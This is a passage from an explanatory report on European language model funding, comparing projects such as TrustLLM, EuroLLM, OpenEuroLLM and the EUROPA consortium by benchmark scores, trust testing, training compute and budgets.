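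| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.5 | 98.5 |
| Ola | 104.1 | 14.0 |

Most models did worse on full talks than on short clips, often because they stopped partway through. Ola did worse on short clips, where it often described the slides instead of transcribing the speech. Summarisation was the hardest task, and some models scored below random text in the right language. Adding video to speech often made no difference or made results worse. The best translations came from Tower+, a successor to UTTER's Tower, although it worked from written transcripts.

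The 23 models included Qwen2.5-Omni, which is the base for two of the four sizes of SpeechLMM 2.0, but not SpeechLMM itself. Qwen2.5-Omni got nearly every word wrong on full conference talks, and meetings are usually longer. Meetween may have fixed this with further training, but the SpeechLMM 2.0 page has no scores yet.

### How the projects tested for trust

The projects worked on most of the "European values" in the call.

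| Value | Work by the projects |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | TrustLLM created bias tests for Danish and Dutch; ELOQUENCE studied bias in speech recognition |
| Reliability | TrustLLM and ELOQUENCE worked on retrieving facts from documents |
| Robustness | ELOQUENCE tested unfamiliar recordings; Meetween tested reworded instructions |
| Privacy | TrustLLM filtered its data; ELOQUENCE explored training without pooling private data; Meetween designed "confidentiality circles" for sensitive information in meetings |
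| Explainability | TrustLLM developed RAG-Ex, a method for explaining answers based on retrieved documents |
| Security and safety | ELOQUENCE kept a person in charge in its emergency pilot |

The clearest figures are on robustness, and they are not encouraging. ELOQUENCE had trouble with unfamiliar recordings. Papi and colleagues tested other developers' models and found that rewording an instruction could change a model's transcription error rate by more than 60 percentage points.

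The mid-term reports contain no bias scores. TrustLLM's datasets are a necessary first step, because measuring bias in Danish requires Danish examples. ELOQUENCE reported early progress on bias, mainly on differences between recording devices. That would help a caller with a cheap phone, but the Commission had asked teams to pay attention to gender and other biases.

ELOQUENCE did the most to work out what European values might mean in practice. Its researchers developed a human rights assessment in which people from several disciplines repeatedly review how a model behaves in each pilot and write guidelines that other projects can reuse. They used Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists values such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law, as the starting point for the wording of a model's answers. Article 2 is a firmer basis than the list in the call, but someone still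 has to interpret its values for particular situations, such as what dignity requires when a model answers a frightened caller.

It is also unclear how independent the assessment is. An assessment should leave open the possibility that the outputs do not respect EU values, but the summary of one report in CORDIS's *Multilingual and Cross-cultural interactions for context-aware, and bias-controlled dialogue systems* states that the report "assesses emerging ELOQUENCE outputs as being respectful of EU values".

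Meetween relied more on documentation. Its team wrote model cards, which are public descriptions of a model's strengths, limits and risks, and devised scenarios to study how users react when a model is biased or overconfident. The card for SpeechLMM 2.0 is unfinished. The sections for eight sets of test results are empty, and there is no section on risks.

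## From the call to larger European language models, 2023 to 2026

After the December 2022 call, European teams began to train language models much larger than TrustLLM's. EuroLLM reached 22 billion parameters in 2026, and a consortium called EUROPA is working on a model with about 500 billion. Some of these models have documented support from the Cluster 4 calls, such as a grant or a dataset, while others are linked to the calls only by having come after them.

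### AI-BOOST and the Large AI Grand Challenge

Alongside the language topic, the Commission opened HORIZON-CL4-2023-HUMAN-01-04, which offered a single EUR 4 million grant for organising AI competitions. Under the conditions reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Open innovation*, the organiser had to pass at least half of the money to outside teams and prepare at least three competitions together with projects from other topics, including the language topic. Five teams applied, and the grant went to the AI-BOOST project.

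The Commission had described contests in which research teams would compare their solutions to scientific problems such as explainability and robustness. AI-BOOST's first competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, was instead for start-ups and small companies that wanted to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. It opened in November 2023 and drew 280 registrations and 94 complete applications, according to AI-BOOST's first report on CORDIS. The three language projects had only just started, and by August 2024 AI-BOOST had done little more than contact them.

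Some sources list four winners and others five. In June 2024 the Commission honoured four companies, which shared EUR 1 million and 8 million processor hours, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* explains that EuroHPC later found more computing time on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, and that AI-BOOST gave it to the proposal in fifth place.

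| Winner | Country | Plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingua Custodia | France | Faster models for finance | Share of 8 million hours |
| Textgain | Belgium | Analysis of hate speech | Share of 8 million hours |
| Tilde | Latvia | Translation and chatbots for Balto-Slavic languages | Share of 8 million hours |
| Unbabel | Portugal | Support for all 24 official EU languages | Share of 8 million hours |
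| Multiverse Computing | Spain | Cheaper training with "quantum-inspired" methods | 800,000 hours |

The first four winners received computing time worth eight times their cash award, if a processor hour is valued at one euro. An equal split would have given each winner 2 million hours, roughly enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens.

The winners had a year to train their models. They then had to either release the models under a licence that allowed at least non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so the competition did not guarantee five new models. In September 2025, Tilde released TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 languages.

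### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

AI-BOOST also runs the more ambitious Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened on 13 February 2026. It required a model with at least 400 billion parameters and would have only one winner. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents the competition as part of its Apply AI Strategy, a later plan to get more European industries to use AI.

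Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, lists the entry conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A company had to lead the bid, and participating companies had to be under EU control. Applicants had to publish their model's weights and comply with the EU's AI Act. They also needed experience building models with over 100 billion parameters, which few European organisations have. None of the three projects from the language topic had built a model even a third of that size.

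EuroHPC JU (2026) offered a prize of up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for one year. As a rough guide, JUPITER in Germany, its largest machine, has about 24,000 graphics processors, and 2.5% of those for a year is about 5 million processor-hours.

Whether that is enough depends on the model's design. In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters. The organisers encouraged a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Training a dense model of 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take around 30 million hours on JUPITER's chips, about six times the amount above. If each token used only 40 billion of the parameters, the same training would take about 2.5 million hours. A team can therefore meet the 400-billion minimum with fairly little computing time, and the total number of parameters is a poor guide to how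 good the model will be.

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. Its model will be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that Domyn had the required experience from earlier models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters.

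Two months later Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 50 times the budget of the December 2022 language topic, to expand its own supercomputer in southern Italy. Around 90% of the money was debt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, writes that companies borrow this way when they are buying hardware rather than hiring researchers.

The EUROPA model is due in 2027. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from October, gives its planned size as about 500 billion parameters. Domyn had just released Domyn Edge, a model with only 4 billion parameters, which it had trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. That works out at nearly three times the computation used to train TrustLLM's model.

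EUROPA's members include IAIS and IIS, two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. These institutes also led OpenGPT-X, whose Teuken models TrustLLM helped to fund. EUROPA therefore shares some people with the earlier work, and it has the same competition organiser as the 2023 call. Neither link shows that the call caused EUROPA, because later decisions set the target size and computing time, and the Commission could have found someone else to run a competition.

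### EuroLLM

EuroLLM has a much stronger link to Cluster 4, but to the 2021 topics rather than the December 2022 call. The first paper, *EuroLLM* (2024), and the reports on the two larger versions all list UTTER's grant among their funding sources.

UTTER also contributed tools. EuroLLM's developers wanted to select educational web pages, but they had ratings only for English pages. They used UTTER's translation model, Tower, to translate rated pages into other languages, and trained a classifier, EuroFilter, on the results. EuroFilter scores each page from 0 to 5. For the 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, the team sorted its non-English web text into three tiers by score and trained the model on the highest-scoring tier last.

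HPLT supplied some of the text for every language except English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, for which the developers used other collections. For the remaining languages, where text was harder to find, they combined HPLT's data with three similar datasets and removed the duplicates.

Cluster 4 grants alone would not have paid for EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model. Martins, Alves and colleagues (*EuroLLM-9B*, 2025) trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, using 400 Nvidia H100 chips on MareNostrum 5. EuroHPC provided the machine time, and the team also had money from the European Research Council and Portugal's pandemic recovery plan.

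The team trained its models from scratch but used some non-European material. Alibaba's Qwen models generated about 1.7 million mathematics samples for the final training phase. The developers then taught the 22-billion-parameter version to follow instructions using the best answers generated by several open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. English made up 60% of the instruction data.

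*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the largest EuroLLM model with other models by their average scores across the official EU languages. A "fully open" model comes with its training data and code. Developers can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model, but usually cannot see the data and code used to train it.

| Model | Openness | General knowledge (MMMLU) | School maths (MGSM) | Translation (WMT24++) |
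|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Fully open | 65.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Fully open | 61.7 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B (France) | Open weights | 76.0 | 90.8 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | Open weights | 75.8 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B (Alibaba) | Open weights | 79.9 | 92.0 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B does better than Apertus, which has three times as many parameters, and practically ties with Google's model at translation. On knowledge and mathematics it is well behind all three open-weight models. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers tested every model without step-by-step reasoning, which Qwen-3 can use.

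Although Unbabel staff helped to build EuroLLM, its 22-billion-parameter version was probably not a product of the Large AI Grand Challenge. It is smaller than the competition's 30-billion-parameter minimum, and its acknowledgements list other EuroHPC awards but not AI-BOOST.

### OpenEuroLLM and Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, is building a family of open models for European languages. Charles University in Prague, which also coordinated HPLT, coordinates the project. Stephan Oepen of the University of Oslo, a co-author of HPLT's dataset paper, has presented the project at workshops.

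In 2026 the consortium released its first official model. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes training on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 graphics processors on Leonardo. Version 3.0 of HPLT's data is one of about nine collections in the mix, which links the model directly to the 2021 data management topic. Around 80% of the tokens are English, mathematics or computer code. The remaining 20%, some 2 trillion tokens, covers more than 30 other languages. That averages about 60 billion tokens per language, though the larger languages get more than the smaller ones.

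OpenEuroLLM gives the exact size as 9.095 billion parameters, so the formula from the TrustLLM estimate gives:

6 × (9.095 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

This is about five times the figure for TrustLLM and almost the same as for EuroLLM-22B, which has more parameters but was trained on less text. A smaller model trained for longer takes less computing power to run afterwards. On Leonardo, whose chips are a version of Nvidia's A100, the run would take 1.2 million processor hours at 40% of the chips' top speed, or about 50 days on 1,024 chips.

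Prelude's design closely follows Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025 after training it on 36 trillion tokens. Prelude's developers used less than a third as much text but published far more about their model than Alibaba did. Outsiders can download the code, the training logs, versions saved partway through training and most of the data, and they can use the model commercially.

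The announcement reports the test results in words, and the scores are in a separate dataset. It describes Prelude as "among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on multilingual tests and as broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size. The English comparison excludes the open-weight models that clearly outperformed EuroLLM.

Prelude is a base model without any safety training. Its developers advise against using it as a chatbot and plan to release an instruction-following version within weeks. They have also begun work on a 32-billion-parameter model, which would need about three and a half times as much computing to train on the same amount of text.

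### From research grants to supercomputer time

OpenEuroLLM gets its EU money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the deployment of technology rather than research. The programme's contribution of EUR 20.6 million, out of a total budget of EUR 37.4 million, is slightly more than the Commission set aside for all three projects in the language topic.

| Recipient | EU money | Computing time |
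|---|---|---|
| HPLT, from 2022 | EUR 3.9 million (Horizon Europe) | Applied for separately |
| TrustLLM, ELOQUENCE and Meetween, from 2023 | EUR 20 million budget (Horizon Europe) | Not part of the grants |
| First four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, 2024 | EUR 1 million (Horizon Europe) | 8 million hours |
| OpenEuroLLM, from 2025 | EUR 20.6 million (Digital Europe) | Not part of the grant |
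| EUROPA, 2026 | No cash prize announced | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |

Winners of the competitions did not have to apply separately for machine time, as HPLT did. But a prize like EUROPA's provides computing time and no money for salaries, so a company needs its own funds to use it. A university group that knows Maltese or Faroese well cannot borrow a billion dollars the way Domyn can.

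### How the models compare with the strongest ones

None of these models is close to the best available. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 70 times as much computing as Prelude required. The Llama model had more than 400 billion parameters, the size that the Commission associated in 2026 with the world's most advanced systems.

Europe's strongest model comes from a private company, the French firm Mistral. It launched Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, describes it as the best model from outside the United States and China. It scored 38 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.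 The leading American models, which are closed, are stronger still. EUROPA would have to overtake all of these to meet its organisers' request, and its rivals will have released new models by 2027.

### Is the funding too small and too scattered?

One criticism of European AI funding is that the effort is too scattered. AI-BOOST's report on CORDIS describes "fragmentation" and "isolated initiatives" among European innovation competitions. The language models give this criticism some support. EuroLLM, TrustLLM, OpenEuroLLM and Tilde trained separate models for overlapping sets of languages, and each had to collect and clean text and find a supercomputer.

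The other complaint is about the amount of funding. SPRIND (2026), Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is giving EUR 125 million to ten teams with new approaches to AI. Each could receive up to EUR 26.5 million, more than the budget for the entire language topic. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the scheme, still calls the money "a launchpad, not the endgame" and wants Europe to place thirty billion-dollar bets on AI companies. His colleague Jano Costard argues that simply copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago will leave Europe "five years behind". On that view, it would be a mistake to put everything into one large language model, and ten different experiments would be more useful than several similar models.

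In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, Cyron and Jitsev argue for building frontier models anyway, because foreign developers or their governments could stop the release of open weights at any time. They write that nobody has yet shown that developers can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. This is a serious objection to the approach of Meetween, which built most of its speech models on Alibaba's models, and to any plan in which European teams only adapt what others release.

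OpenEuroLLM measures success differently. Its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* states three aims: to be "truly open", to comply with EU rules, and to preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity". A model can achieve the first two without being the best in the world. Cyron and Jitsev even give a reason for openness, as they think researchers cannot properly assess a model's risks without knowing how its developers trained it. Researchers can study Prelude this way, but a 9-billion-parameter base model may reveal little about the risks of much larger systems.

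The language argument for European models is only partly convincing. EuroLLM translates as well as much better-funded models of its size, which suggests that careful work on data can make up for a small budget. But people also want a model to reason and answer questions correctly in their own language, and Qwen and Gemma did better at those tasks, on average, across the EU's official languages.

Even if EUROPA succeeded, running the model for the public would remain a problem. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) maintains that Europe can already train a frontier model but would need "massive new infrastructure" to serve hundreds of millions of people. Domyn has an interest in seeing that infrastructure built, but the EuroHPC award covers a year of computing, and people would expect to use the model for longer.
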